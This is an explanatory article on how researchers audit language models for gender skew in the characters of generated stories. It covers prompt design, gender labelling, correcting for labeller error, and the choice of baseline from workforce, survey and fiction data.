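# Auditing language models for subtle gender skew in the people they write about

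## What a gender skew in generated stories is

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a new text each time it receives a request, even if the request is the same. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 short stories about a doctor without specifying the doctor's gender, and the doctor is a man in 70 stories and a woman in 30. The imbalance across the whole set is a gender skew, although no single story is wrong, since plenty of doctors are men and a story usually has to give its doctor a gender. Researchers look for skews by auditing, which means asking the model under study, called the target model, for many texts and counting who appears in them.

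The skew comes from the way a model generates text. It writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. For example, if a story has reached the words "The doctor put down", the model might give "his" a probability of 0.7 and "her" a probability of 0.3. The draw settles the doctor's gender for the rest of the story, because later pronouns will follow the first. In other stories a first name settles it earlier, or nothing ever does. The model and the prompt together determine the probability of every possible story. The chance that the next story will have a male doctor is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that have one.

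The skew is a property of the model's probability distribution, and each story is one draw from it. A single male doctor is very weak evidence of skew, because a model with no skew would write one half the time and the model in the example writes one 70% of the time. Sampling settings also affect the results. If the software always picks the most probable token, a 70–30 split in favor of "he" at the deciding pronoun produces a male doctor every time.

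Two definitions make the lean measurable. The male share is the number of characters labelled male divided by the number labelled male or female, for one occupation and one set of prompts:

male share = male characters ÷ (male characters + female characters)

The male share excludes stories that never reveal the doctor's gender and stories with a non-binary doctor. A pile with 56 men, 24 women and 20 doctors of unstated gender therefore also has a male share of 70 percent. The skew is the male share minus a baseline, in percentage points. The baseline is the share an audit compares the male share with. Against a baseline of 50 percent, the doctor stories have a skew of 20 points. If men made up 60 percent of the doctors in some country, the skew against that workforce would be 10 points. People disagree about which baseline is right.

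Skew is defined "for one occupation" because pooling occupations can hide it. If a model made every doctor a man and every nurse a woman, the male share across equal numbers of each would be 50 percent, which would look like no skew. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in real models. The study collected more than 1.5 million personas, or short profiles of invented workers, from four models across 41 occupations, and the models mostly returned one dominant gender per occupation. Van der Linden and colleagues call this modal generation, as opposed to distributional generation, which spreads the outputs over the groups. The doctor who is male in 70 of 100 stories is a milder case and harder to notice, because a set of five stories will include at least one woman doctor about five times in six.

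### What makes a skew subtle

In the plainest sense, a skew is "subtle" when the shift in the share is small. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) reports on 360 occupational narratives that ChatGPT wrote from gender-neutral prompts. Of these, 188 had a male protagonist and 172 a female one, so the male share was 52.2 percent, or 2.2 points above parity. Fair coin tosses would land at least that far from an even split about 40 percent of the time, so the total on its own is not evidence of a skew. The total also pools male-dominated, balanced and female-dominated occupations, which skew in different directions, so a small overall figure is compatible with large skews within those groups.

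A skew can also be large and still affect very few conversations. For example, if a model handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 asked for a story about a doctor, a skew of 20 points would replace a woman with a man in about 2,000 stories a day, or one conversation in 50,000. Someone who read a random sample of the day's conversations would almost certainly miss it. To find it, an auditor would have to think to request stories about doctors, and a skew confined to an occupation that nobody thought to test would remain.

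Other skews appear only under certain prompts. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives an example, although it concerns patients in clinical vignettes and not characters in stories. ChatGPT made 70 percent of the patients female, so an auditor who saw only the total would have reported a skew towards women. But in cardiology and urology, all four models tested made every patient male. The proportions differed greatly between medical specialties, but overall they hardly changed with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

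Prompt wording alone can have a sizeable effect. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a test of the image generator Midjourney on 67 occupations, with no gender in the prompt. Midjourney drew a man in 82.1 percent of images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7 percent when it described the role instead. The test produced only one image per occupation and wording, so it cannot give a male share for any single occupation, and its results may not carry over to prose. Still, the 16-point gap is nearly as large as the whole skew in the doctor example. Other cues in a prompt may also matter. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how stating the gender of the child who will receive a story changes the roles and traits the model writes about. An audit whose prompts never mention a reader would miss such a shift.

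### Portrayal, description and treatment

The male share records who is portrayed but not how the story describes them. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories written by AI, cites an early finding by Lucy and Bamman that stories by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. A model could write equal numbers of male and female doctors and still describe them in these different ways.

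Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found roughly that combination in *More of the Same*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1, all now more than two years old, for personas and biographies in 63 occupations without mentioning gender. On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, even in most male-dominated occupations in the United States. The exceptions were plumbers, carpenters and a few other manual trades. With the skew now towards women, the next question was whether the descriptions had changed too.

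Mickel and colleagues identified the words that statistically distinguished women from men within each occupation, then compared them with the words the same models used when a prompt explicitly asked for a woman or a man. When the prompt left gender unstated, the vocabulary for women resembled the vocabulary the models used when asked for a woman, and likewise for men. The difference was statistically significant in all three models, and on average it grew from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini. More women in the stories therefore meant more text with stereotyped wording. A developer who corrects only the male share, which is the easiest part to count, does not fix this wording.

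Unequal treatment of real people is a separate problem from skew in generated stories. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports that ChatGPT, when it wrote and evaluated résumés, treated women as younger and less experienced, and rated older male applicants more highly. In a hiring system, an applicant could lose a job because of this. Auditors usually test for unequal treatment by changing only the name on an application and comparing the scores. They don't compute a male share, because they already know the applicant's gender. A model might pass this test and still write 70 male doctors in 100, or fail it and write equal numbers of men and women, so evidence about one problem is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

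### Whether portrayals change what people believe

If nobody is turned down for a job, the main reason to care about a skewed share is its effect on readers. Mickel and colleagues use a standard definition of representational harm based on this effect, in which a system's outputs shape how people understand a social group and so affect the group's standing. Experimenters have tested parts of this causal claim, mostly with material that people made.

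The oldest evidence concerns children. Olsson and Martiny (2018), in *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls’ and Women’s Gender Stereotypes*, reviewed studies in which girls saw women in unexpected jobs, often in storybooks or commercials. Brief exposure generally weakened the girls' stereotypes about occupations, but it often didn't change what they wanted to become, and in some studies the effect on stereotypes had disappeared a week later. In one experiment, third and fourth graders read eight stories over four weeks. Those who read about women in traditionally masculine roles held weaker stereotypes afterwards, but only about the roles in the stories. A three-year school programme did raise girls' interest in non-traditional careers, but its materials also told the girls directly that anybody can do any job with the right training, so the portrayals may not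 have caused the increase.

In a more recent experiment, *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), a research assistant read two very short stories aloud to each of 336 children aged six to eleven. In one version the boys loved maths and the girls loved reading, in another the roles were reversed, and a control version was about sport. The children then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person pairs ideas such as "boy" and "maths". Children who heard the reversed stories associated maths with boys less strongly than children who heard the stereotyped ones. The stereotyped stories also strengthened the association relative to the control group, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the control group later instead of assigning children to it at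 random. The stories had no significant effect on how strongly children associated maths with themselves.

Text has had less effect on adults. In an experiment reported in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans searched Google for either images or news text about 22 occupations each, and rated every occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. People who searched for images gave more strongly gendered ratings than the control group, by 0.06 on average, while those who searched for text did not differ from the control group.

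The experiment does not show that text is harmless. Its equivalence test could rule out only effects of 0.11 or more, nearly twice the effect it found for images. Much of the text that participants found also gave no gender. A story that calls its doctor "he" on every page exposes readers to gender more strongly than a neutral job description does.

Two experiments did involve text from language models, but they measured what people wrote with a model's help, not what they believed afterwards. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories on a phone. Most saw next-word suggestions from a model that the researchers had steered towards particular characters. In a story that began with a visit to the doctor, participants without suggestions wrote 6.33 male doctors for every female one. That is a male share of about 86 percent, much more lopsided than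 the model in the opening example. Suggestions of a male doctor raised the share to about 88 percent, and suggestions of a female doctor lowered it to about 55 percent. People overrode the female suggestions more often than the male ones.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, gave 123 students in a supervised lab a short biography and asked for a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some with a neutral chatbot, and some with one that had hidden instructions to favour stereotyped jobs. The outcome was the proportion of essays recommending an occupation in which the subject's own gender holds more than 60 percent of American jobs:

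| Condition | Essays | Recommended a stereotyped occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased chatbot | 42 | 71.4 percent |
| No AI | 40 | 45.0 percent |
| Neutral chatbot | 41 | 39.0 percent |

The 26-point gap between the biased chatbot and no AI is large, and no student in the biased group reported noticing unusual suggestions. But the groups were small, all the students came from a single course, and the chatbot's advice was on the screen while they wrote. An essay that repeats the advice may only show that the student was willing to accept it. Hossain and colleagues also point out that an earlier German study, which found no transfer of bias into students' writing, used an assistant that had shown no measurable bias.

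None of these experiments had people read whole stories by a model and then tested their beliefs or ambitions. The two that used model text also used assistants that the researchers had strongly skewed in one direction, so they didn't test a subtle skew. Baumler and Daumé estimated the effect of milder mixtures by interpolating linearly between their two extremes. By that estimate, a 20-point change in the share of suggested doctors who are male would change the male share of the finished stories by six or seven points. It is unknown whether real writers would respond this way, because nobody in the experiment wrote with a model that had only a slight skew.

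## Eliciting the stories and labelling the characters' gender

An audit starts with a prompt that gives a character's occupation but not their gender, so the model must either choose a gender or avoid indicating one. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used a plain prompt with no hint that they were measuring gender. They asked ten models for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given occupation, and repeated the request 75 times per model for each of 106 occupations.

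A prompt can also state the gender, for example by asking for a story about a woman who is a doctor. These stories cannot reveal a skew in who appears, because the prompt fixes the male share, but they can show whether a model describes men and women differently. The auditor also knows the right label for each story, so the stories can be used to check a labelling program. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) collected 9,600 narratives in each setting from OLMo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the stated-gender narratives to check the program that labelled the narratives whose prompts left gender unstated.

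An open prompt can still mention gender. The OLMo 3 prompt included the instruction to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". This probably makes ungendered characters rarer, which is convenient, but it also introduces the word "gender". All the open prompts in the study contain this hint, so its effect can't be isolated.

There is reason to expect that mentioning gender in a prompt will affect the gender of the characters. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open-weight models pairs of prompts that differed in whether they mentioned gender. In most of the models, mentioning it shifted the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" by about 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). "They" became more likely and "he" less likely. Those prompts asked about people with physical attributes such as a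 moustache or long hair, and the answer was often a single word, so the effect on a story about a doctor could be much smaller.

A prompt detail unrelated to gender can change how often characters are female. Half of the OLMo 3 prompts said that the worker had a university education, and including this detail doubled the odds of a female character in the same occupation. For example, if half of the characters without a degree were women, about two thirds of the characters with a degree would be women.

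### A free story or a form

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) used two versions of their story prompt. In the first, they ask for a short story about "one clearly identifiable protagonist" with a given job in a given country. In the second, they also require the story to state the protagonist's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and to end with four lines that repeat them, the first beginning "Protagonist gender:". *The Personality Trap* (2026) uses a stricter form, in which the model must return its whole answer as JSON, a format made of named fields, one of which is "gender".

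A form saves most of the labelling work, since a program can read the field, but it measures a different behaviour. A model writing a free story can leave out the doctor's gender, while a compulsory field removes that option and draws attention to gender. In a trial on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zheng and colleagues compared prompts that required a gender with prompts that did not. They measured the change as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The average was 0.09, which for a split between two genders is roughly the divergence between male shares of 33 and 67 percent. Some of it will be sampling noise, because two small samples from the same distribution also differ a little. Zheng and colleagues never pool stories from the two kinds of prompt, which seems right given a difference of this size.

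The order of the fields matters too if the model invents the occupation. The form in *The Personality Trap* puts the name, age and gender before the job. Because a model generates text in order, it produces the character's gender first and then a job for that character. An audit of the gender of fictional doctors needs to give the occupation in the prompt, so that it comes before the gender.

### Wording and templates

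Suppose that 60 percent of a country's doctors are men. If the prompt asks for "a doctor", the model can write men 60 percent of the time, or half the time. "A typical doctor" asks for the most common kind, so a man is a defensible answer every time, and an auditor would learn very little from a male share of 100 percent about how the model handles ordinary requests. "Realistic" is a milder word of the same sort, since it implies that the stories should match the world. When Zheng and colleagues changed a neutral wording to a realistic one in the same trial, the average divergence was 0.02, about the distance between male shares of 41 and 59 percent. The language of the prompt had a larger effect, with matched requests producing 68.4 percent women in English and 43.2 percent in Chinese.

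An auditor therefore must choose between one fixed template and many. With a single template, every occupation and every model receives the same words, so a difference between doctors and nurses cannot come from the phrasing, though the overall level of skew still can. Gao and Kreiss made minimal changes to prompts from earlier bias studies and found that the measured bias frequently shifted or reversed direction. They want tests that do not look like tests to the model. Zheng and colleagues responded to the same kind of instability by using one neutral English wording throughout, reasoning that different wordings produce different distributions and an average would blur them.

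An audit can combine these positions by using several ordinary-sounding templates, collecting the same number of stories with each, and calculating the male share for each template before averaging. If 55 percent of doctors are male under one template and 85 percent under another, the 30-point difference is probably a more useful finding than the 70 percent average, which describes neither template.

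### A fresh context for each story

Each story also needs a new conversation, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. Chen and colleagues opened a separate session for each one. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing earlier answers affects later ones. They asked GPT-4o the same multiple-choice questions 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row within one conversation. When the question called for a random pick among four options, the model's favourite came up 77 percent of the time in separate conversations and 29 percent of the time within one, close to the 25 percent of an even spread. The model evened out its picks when it could see the earlier ones. When the question asked for a preference, the drop was smaller, from 89 to 68 percent.

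It is uncertain how much asking for several characters at once changes the gender balance in stories, because a story request differs from a request for a random pick or a stated preference. One small example suggests that it can balance the genders completely. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), GPT-4o produced a set of ten personas in which men and women strictly alternated, five of each. An auditor who asked for ten doctors at once might likewise measure a male share of exactly 50 percent, even if the same model would write seven men for ten separate users. Separate requests are also closer to real use, since most people who want a story ask for only one.

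### Reading the character's gender

The stories that Chen and colleagues collected averaged 1,388 words, which comes to about 11 million words per model. Few research teams can read that much, so a program usually labels the characters' gender and people check a sample.

The simplest program counts pronouns, but it fails on two common kinds of story. A first-person narrator may never be called "he" or "she". Among the stated-gender OLMo 3 narratives, 15.9 percent were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. In a story with several characters, many of the pronouns refer to someone other than the character being labelled. If a woman doctor spends most of the story treating a man, "he" may well outnumber "she".

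Coreference resolution works out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, so that the program counts only the right character's pronouns. *Neutrality Bites*, the study of animal stories, used the FastCoref package for this and compared its labels with human ones on 200 stories, 50 from each of four categories. All 50 "masculine" labels were correct. Ten of the 50 "feminine" labels were wrong, because those animals had neutral pronouns or none. The program missed no feminine characters in the sample, so the study's count of feminine animals is probably a little too high.

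Chen and colleagues infer gender from the character's name instead, so their prompt asks for a full name. A package called nomquamgender estimates how strongly each name is associated with one gender, and they dropped only the names that it scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The method matched their hand labels on 98.77 percent of 3,000 stories, probably because models tend to choose names with an obvious gender. But the excluded range is so narrow that a name that belongs to men 52 percent of the time counts as male, so the method would make many more errors on stories from a model that often used names like Robin or Alex.

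Zheng and colleagues ruled out names as evidence. Their labeller is a language model that must quote the words it relies on, and the only evidence allowed for gender is an explicit statement, the character's own pronouns or family terms such as "mother". A first-person narrator whose gender is indicated only by the name Dr Maria Lopez would therefore be left unlabelled, whereas the other study's rule would label her a woman. Most readers would also take Maria for a woman, so the rule that counts names is closer to how readers interpret the stories. The stricter rule makes fewer guesses but leaves more characters unlabelled. A human check of the strict labeller found an average precision of 0.905, so about nine in ten of its labels were correct, but this figure also covers race, religion and sexual orientation, which are harder to identify than gender.

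A language-model judge can also use every cue at once. Gadhia and colleagues gave each narrative to Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, and asked whether the worker was male, female or of unstated gender, with names, pronouns and descriptions all allowed as evidence. On the 9,600 stated-gender narratives, the results were:

| Label compared with the gender in the prompt | Narratives |
|---|---|
| Same gender | 90.5 percent |
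| "None" | 4.0 percent |
| Other gender | 5.5 percent |

The judge clearly inferred some characters' gender from cues other than pronouns. Only 9.5 percent of all labels failed to match, so even if all of those were for first-person narratives, the judge labelled at least 40 percent of the first-person narratives correctly.

The figures reflect both the judge's errors and OLMo 3's behaviour. A correct label would count as a mismatch if the model wrote about a man when asked for a woman, or if the narrative never revealed the worker's gender and the judge answered "none". The judge's accuracy may therefore be higher than 90.5 percent. But a model told to write about a woman may mark her gender more clearly than one left to choose, so the open narratives may be harder to label than the ones in the check.

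*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) counted all the gendered words in each children's story instead of identifying a main character. It used a list of 14,255 terms, including names such as "Patrick", and subtracted the female proportion from the male one. GPT-4o's stories had an average gap of 0.43, which means that about 72 percent of the gendered words were male. The gap fell to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for one personality trait or type of ending, another case of an added detail changing the result. The method needs no coreference and almost always returns a value. But a story about a woman doctor, her father and her two sons can be mostly male by this count, so the results are not comparable with the share of main characters who are male.

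### Correcting for label errors

If the auditor knows how often the labeller errs, simple algebra recovers the true male share. Take only the characters that receive a male or female label, and let:

- *s* be the true male share,
- *r* be the male share that the labeller reports,
- *a* be the probability that it labels a male character male,
- *b* be the probability that it labels a female character female.

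The reported share consists of the men it reads correctly plus the women it mistakes for men:

*r* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)

Solving for *s* gives the correction:

*s* = (*r* + *b* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

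In the OLMo 3 check, 5.5 of every 96 narratives with a gender label had the wrong one, or about 6 percent. If the errors are symmetric, *a* and *b* are both 0.94, and a true male share of 70 percent is measured as 0.70 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.676, or about 68 percent. Putting 0.676 into the correction returns 0.70. Symmetric errors at this rate shrink any skew, measured as the distance from 50 percent, by 12 percent of its size, and they cannot create a skew in a balanced model.

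Unequal errors can. Gadhia and colleagues do not give separate error rates for men and women, and an average of 6 percent is compatible with quite different pairs:

| Labeller's errors | True share 50 percent | True share 70 percent | True share 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent of men, 6 percent of women | 50 | 68 | 85 |
| 2 percent of men, 10 percent of women | 54 | 72 | 89 |
| 10 percent of men, 2 percent of women | 46 | 64 | 81 |

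In the second row, a perfectly balanced model appears to have a skew of 4 points. That is nearly twice the 2.2-point lean in the 360 ChatGPT narratives described earlier. An error of this size hardly matters when the skew is 20 points, but an audit looking for a skew of a few points needs a labelling error rate for each gender.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the auditor has to estimate *a* and *b* from a limited number of checked stories. With *n* stories in the audit, and *m* and *f* checked stories about men and women, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as approximately:

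[ *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + *s*² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m* + (1 − *s*)² × *b*(1 − *b*) ÷ *f* ] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

If 70 percent of 1,000 stories are truly about men, the labeller has the same 6 percent error rate for both genders, and 100 stories about each gender are checked, the corrected share has a 95 percent margin of about 5 points either way. The uncorrected share has a margin of about 3 points, but it is centred on the wrong value. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the error rate for men, who are the majority, so further checks should go mainly to stories about men. Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive procedure that divides the checks in this way.

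Stories that state the character's gender make it easy to check the labeller's accuracy. The correction for labelling errors still works if the checked stories have a different mix of men and women from the audited ones, as long as the labeller's error rates for men and for women are the same in both sets.

That condition can fail when an audit compares several models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. The quantity *a* + *b* − 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For one judge in biology, it was 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates can then reverse the result. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, this correction confidently ranked the more accurate model as worse.

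A character's gender is much easier to judge than the correctness of a biology answer, so a reversal on that scale is unlikely in an audit of stories, but smaller distortions are quite possible. Suppose two models both write 70 percent men, and the labeller errs on 2 percent of one model's characters and 10 percent of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes more often in the first person. The audit would then report 69 percent men for the first model and 66 percent for the second. Checking a sample of labels from each target model separately would reveal the difference in error rates.

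### Characters with no stated gender

The formula above covers only characters with a gender. Many stories don't give one, and the masculine share depends heavily on whether those stories are counted. *Neutrality Bites* asked six models to continue a sentence in which a talking animal says that it must go somewhere. The study varied the animal, the place and the temperature, and requested 50 continuations of each combination, for a total of 23,800 stories. The animal was masculine in 40.6 percent of them and feminine in 2.2 percent. In the rest it had a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", or no pronoun. Masculine animals therefore appear in about 41 percent of all the stories, but in about 95 percent of those that give the animal a gender.

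In counts, that is 9,673 masculine animals and 513 feminine ones. The male share is 95 percent of the animals with a gender, while masculine animals appear in 41 percent of all the stories. If a fifth of the "feminine" labels are wrong, as in the hand-checked sample, the male share rises only to 96 percent, so label error is a minor matter here compared with the choice of denominator. The same choice changes the ranking of the models:

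| Writer | Masculine, percent of all stories | Feminine, percent of all stories | Male share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 78 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2 | 2.8 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 | 1.7 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 97 |
| People in a survey | 39.8 | 13.4 | 75 |

Mistral wrote the second-fewest masculine animals as a percentage of all stories, but it also wrote only nine feminine ones in 4,200 stories, which gives it the highest male share in the table. The people in the last row were 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism outlet, who continued almost the same sentence. They wrote masculine animals about as often as the average model did but six times as many feminine ones, a difference that the masculine column alone doesn't show. Their sentence always sent the animal to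 a river, but the models' male share was still 92 percent when only river stories were counted.

Dividing the number of male characters by all stories measures how often a reader meets a male character, while dividing by gendered characters measures how often the model picks male when it picks a gender. Audits can compare the second figure with workforce statistics, in which nearly everyone has a recorded gender. But a male share of 95 percent looks the same whether the model gave a gender to every character or to one in ten. Zheng and colleagues handle this by reporting both the proportion of outputs with a usable label and the composition of those outputs. Gadhia and colleagues leave narratives labelled "none" out of their regression, so their odds apply only to workers who received a gender.

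Characters whose gender is never stated may be more common in some occupations than in others, in which case leaving them out could skew the comparison. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, searched billions of words of human text for phrases such as "male nurse" and "female carpenter". They expected people to mention gender when it was surprising. On Reddit, people instead mentioned it more often for occupations in which women predominate, with a correlation of 0.49 between the female share of an occupation and how often either gender was mentioned. A model with the same habit would leave gender unstated for more carpenters than nurses, so the male share of carpenters would be calculated from a smaller fraction of their stories. This evidence is indirect, because the study counted adjectives, while most stories reveal gender through pronouns and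 names.

Ju and colleagues also cite evidence from psychology that people see men as more typical of "person" than women. If so, readers may picture many unmarked characters as men, and the male share would understate how strongly the characters they imagine lean male. *Neutrality Bites* similarly argues that models that avoid gender can end up erasing women. The numbers for animals support that, since the models avoided gender more than people did and had far fewer feminine characters. These numbers don't settle the question for human characters, which models may well treat differently.

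A doctor may have no gender label because the story never gives the doctor's gender or because the labeller missed it. Only in the second case is there a correct label to recover. Suppose all 20 unlabelled doctors in the earlier set, which also had 56 men and 24 women, are labelling failures. The true male share is then between 56 percent, if all 20 are women, and 76 percent, if all 20 are men. Reading those 20 stories by hand would take about an hour and remove the doubt.

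### Characters outside the two categories

Non-binary characters are hard to count because the most common sign of one, the pronoun "they", is also the usual way to avoid stating a gender. A program that looks only at pronouns cannot tell the two uses apart. *Neutrality Bites* puts "they" and "it" in a single neutral category, which makes little difference to its results because only two of its 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal. The package that Chen and colleagues used works from names, so it cannot record a non-binary character. Gadhia and colleagues treat gender as binary because the American labour statistics they compare with do so. The labeller in Zheng and colleagues' study can record a non-binary character if the text explicitly says so, but their population data have only two sexes, so these characters are excluded from the comparison and counted only in the proportion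 of outputs without a usable label.

Non-binary examples are also very rare. *The Impostor is Among Us* found no non-binary persona among its ten. Ju and colleagues found the adjective "non-binary" attached to an occupation only 40 times in about 3 billion words of Wikipedia and 101 times in about 119 billion words of Reddit, and they left it out of their analysis.

Ju and colleagues cite estimates that 1 percent or slightly less of the American population is non-binary. If a model made 1 percent of its characters non-binary, a set of 75 stories about doctors would still include no non-binary doctor almost half the time, so a zero for one occupation is very weak evidence of skew. Across all 106 occupations in Chen and colleagues' design, the same model would write about 80 non-binary characters in 7,950 stories, so a total of zero would be strong evidence that a model hardly ever writes them.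 Auditors can therefore draw conclusions about non-binary characters if they pool the occupations and use a labeller that has a category for these characters.

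## Comparing the male share with a baseline

Suppose an audit finds that 70 percent of the doctors in a model's stories are men. To call that a skew, the auditor has to subtract a baseline, and plausible baselines for doctors range from under 30 percent to about 86 percent.

Most American audits take their baseline from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's source for employment figures. Its 2025 averages have no single row for doctors. Women were 41.7 percent of "other physicians", a category that includes 929,000 of the country's roughly one million doctors, and 25.9 percent of surgeons, so men were 58.3 and 74.1 percent. The male share also changes over time. In 2011, it was 66 percent for physicians and surgeons combined, based on the 34 percent share for women in the bureau's *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012).

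Other countries differ much more. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that in 2023 women made up over half of doctors in its average member state for the first time. Their share was more than 70 percent in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, and about 25 percent in Japan and Korea. The phone experiment described earlier provides a baseline for human-written fiction. People writing without a model's suggestions made about 86 percent of their doctors men.

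| Baseline for doctors | Male share, percent | Skew of a model at 70 percent, points |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic countries, 2023 | under 30 | over +40 |
| Parity | 50 | +20 |
| US physicians other than surgeons, 2025 | 58.3 | +11.7 |
| US physicians and surgeons, 2011 | 66 | +4 |
| US surgeons, 2025 | 74.1 | −4.1 |
| Japan and Korea, 2023 | about 75 | about −5 |
| Stories people wrote on a phone | about 86 | about −16 |

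The same model is heavily skewed towards men by Baltic standards and skewed towards women by the standard of amateur storytellers.

### The dispute over baselines

Parity is the simplest choice. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes a common version, which counts a model as unbiased if it mentions different social groups equally often. Parity needs no data, never goes out of date and carries over none of the discrimination that shaped the workforce. But it can misdescribe the world. In the United States, 97.1 percent of preschool and kindergarten teachers are women, so a model that made half of them men would mislead anyone who used its output as information. In a historical setting the result can be absurd. Van der Linden and colleagues cite Google's Gemini image generator, which drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

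A workforce baseline avoids that problem, and anyone can check it. The objection is that it treats existing inequality as correct. If women are rare in an occupation because employers kept them out, a model that reproduces that imbalance gets a skew of zero. The workforce also changes slowly. Nearly a third of doctors in OECD countries are over 55, so today's share still partly reflects who got into medical school more than thirty years ago. Van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues both compare their models with the American workforce but say that it isn't a target. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) treats a group's census share as a lower standard, which a model would have to exceed to over-represent an under-served group.

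The baseline also varies between years. Van der Linden and colleagues used 2023 data, in which 46 percent of doctors were women, over four points more than in the 2025 figure. Survey noise or a different grouping of doctors is a likelier explanation than women leaving medicine at that rate. The Bureau warns that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with other years, because a government shutdown stopped it from collecting data in October. A measured skew of three or four points could therefore come from the baseline rather than from the model.

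In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) argue for reporting both comparisons. Their normative score is the percentage of occupations that a model treats as balanced, with each gender between 45 and 55 percent. Their descriptive score is the percentage that it places in the same category (balanced, mostly female or mostly male) as national statistics do. They tested ten older models that fill in missing words. On British occupations, the large version of one of them, RoBERTa, had a normative score of 0 percent and a descriptive score of 34.6 percent, and all its matches were mostly female occupations. A model that treated every occupation as mostly female would get the same result, so partial agreement with the workforce doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything about who does which job.

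An occupation's category also depends on the cut-off. American physicians are 58.3 percent men, which counts as mostly male under the 55 percent cut-off but would be neutral under the 60 percent cut-off that Hossain and colleagues use. Touileb and colleagues list doctors in France and Norway as balanced.

Choosing a country for the baseline is hard because an English prompt about "a doctor" doesn't say where the doctor works. The choice can greatly affect how skewed a model appears, as a related audit shows. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) had models rate a job candidate's personality, changing only the candidate's sex, and compared the gap between the ratings for women and men with the gap in how real women and men describe themselves. For emotionality, Claude Opus 4.5 prompted in Korean produced a gap of 2.04 standard deviations, about five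 times the human gap in Korea (0.41) but only about twice the American one (0.98). The study covers traits, not occupations, and rating a stranger differs from describing oneself, but national baselines for occupations vary just as widely.

Stereotype ratings are another kind of baseline. Chen and colleagues took ratings from a 2003 study in which people judged occupations on a scale from 1 (entirely female) to 7 (entirely male), and converted them to percentages by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so a rating of 5.2 becomes 70 percent. This baseline can show whether a model reproduces what people believe about a job when the belief and the workforce differ. But people who rate a job 5 are not estimating that two thirds of its workers are men, so a difference in percentage points between the model and the ratings means little. Comparing rankings is safer because it only tests whether the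 model and the raters put occupations in the same order from most female to most male. All ten of the models that Chen and colleagues tested ranked occupations more like the raters than like the workforce. A model that matched the ratings perfectly would be just as stereotyped as the raters, so agreement with them should not be counted as a good result.

Human-written fiction is a comparable baseline, since it is what people would otherwise read. But it has the largest male share in the table, so almost any skew towards men would seem acceptable by that standard. The 86 percent figure comes from short pieces with one fixed opening, and published novels, children's books or television scripts could give quite different figures.

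The last candidate for a baseline is an earlier version of the same model. Gadhia and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo 3, which has only learned to predict text, with versions from three later stages of training. Comparing versions avoids the argument about what is fair and suits a developer who wants to know whether an update changed anything, but it can't establish whether either version is acceptable. A model that writes 70 percent men would look like progress if the earlier version wrote 82 percent, but like a serious regression if it wrote 55 percent.

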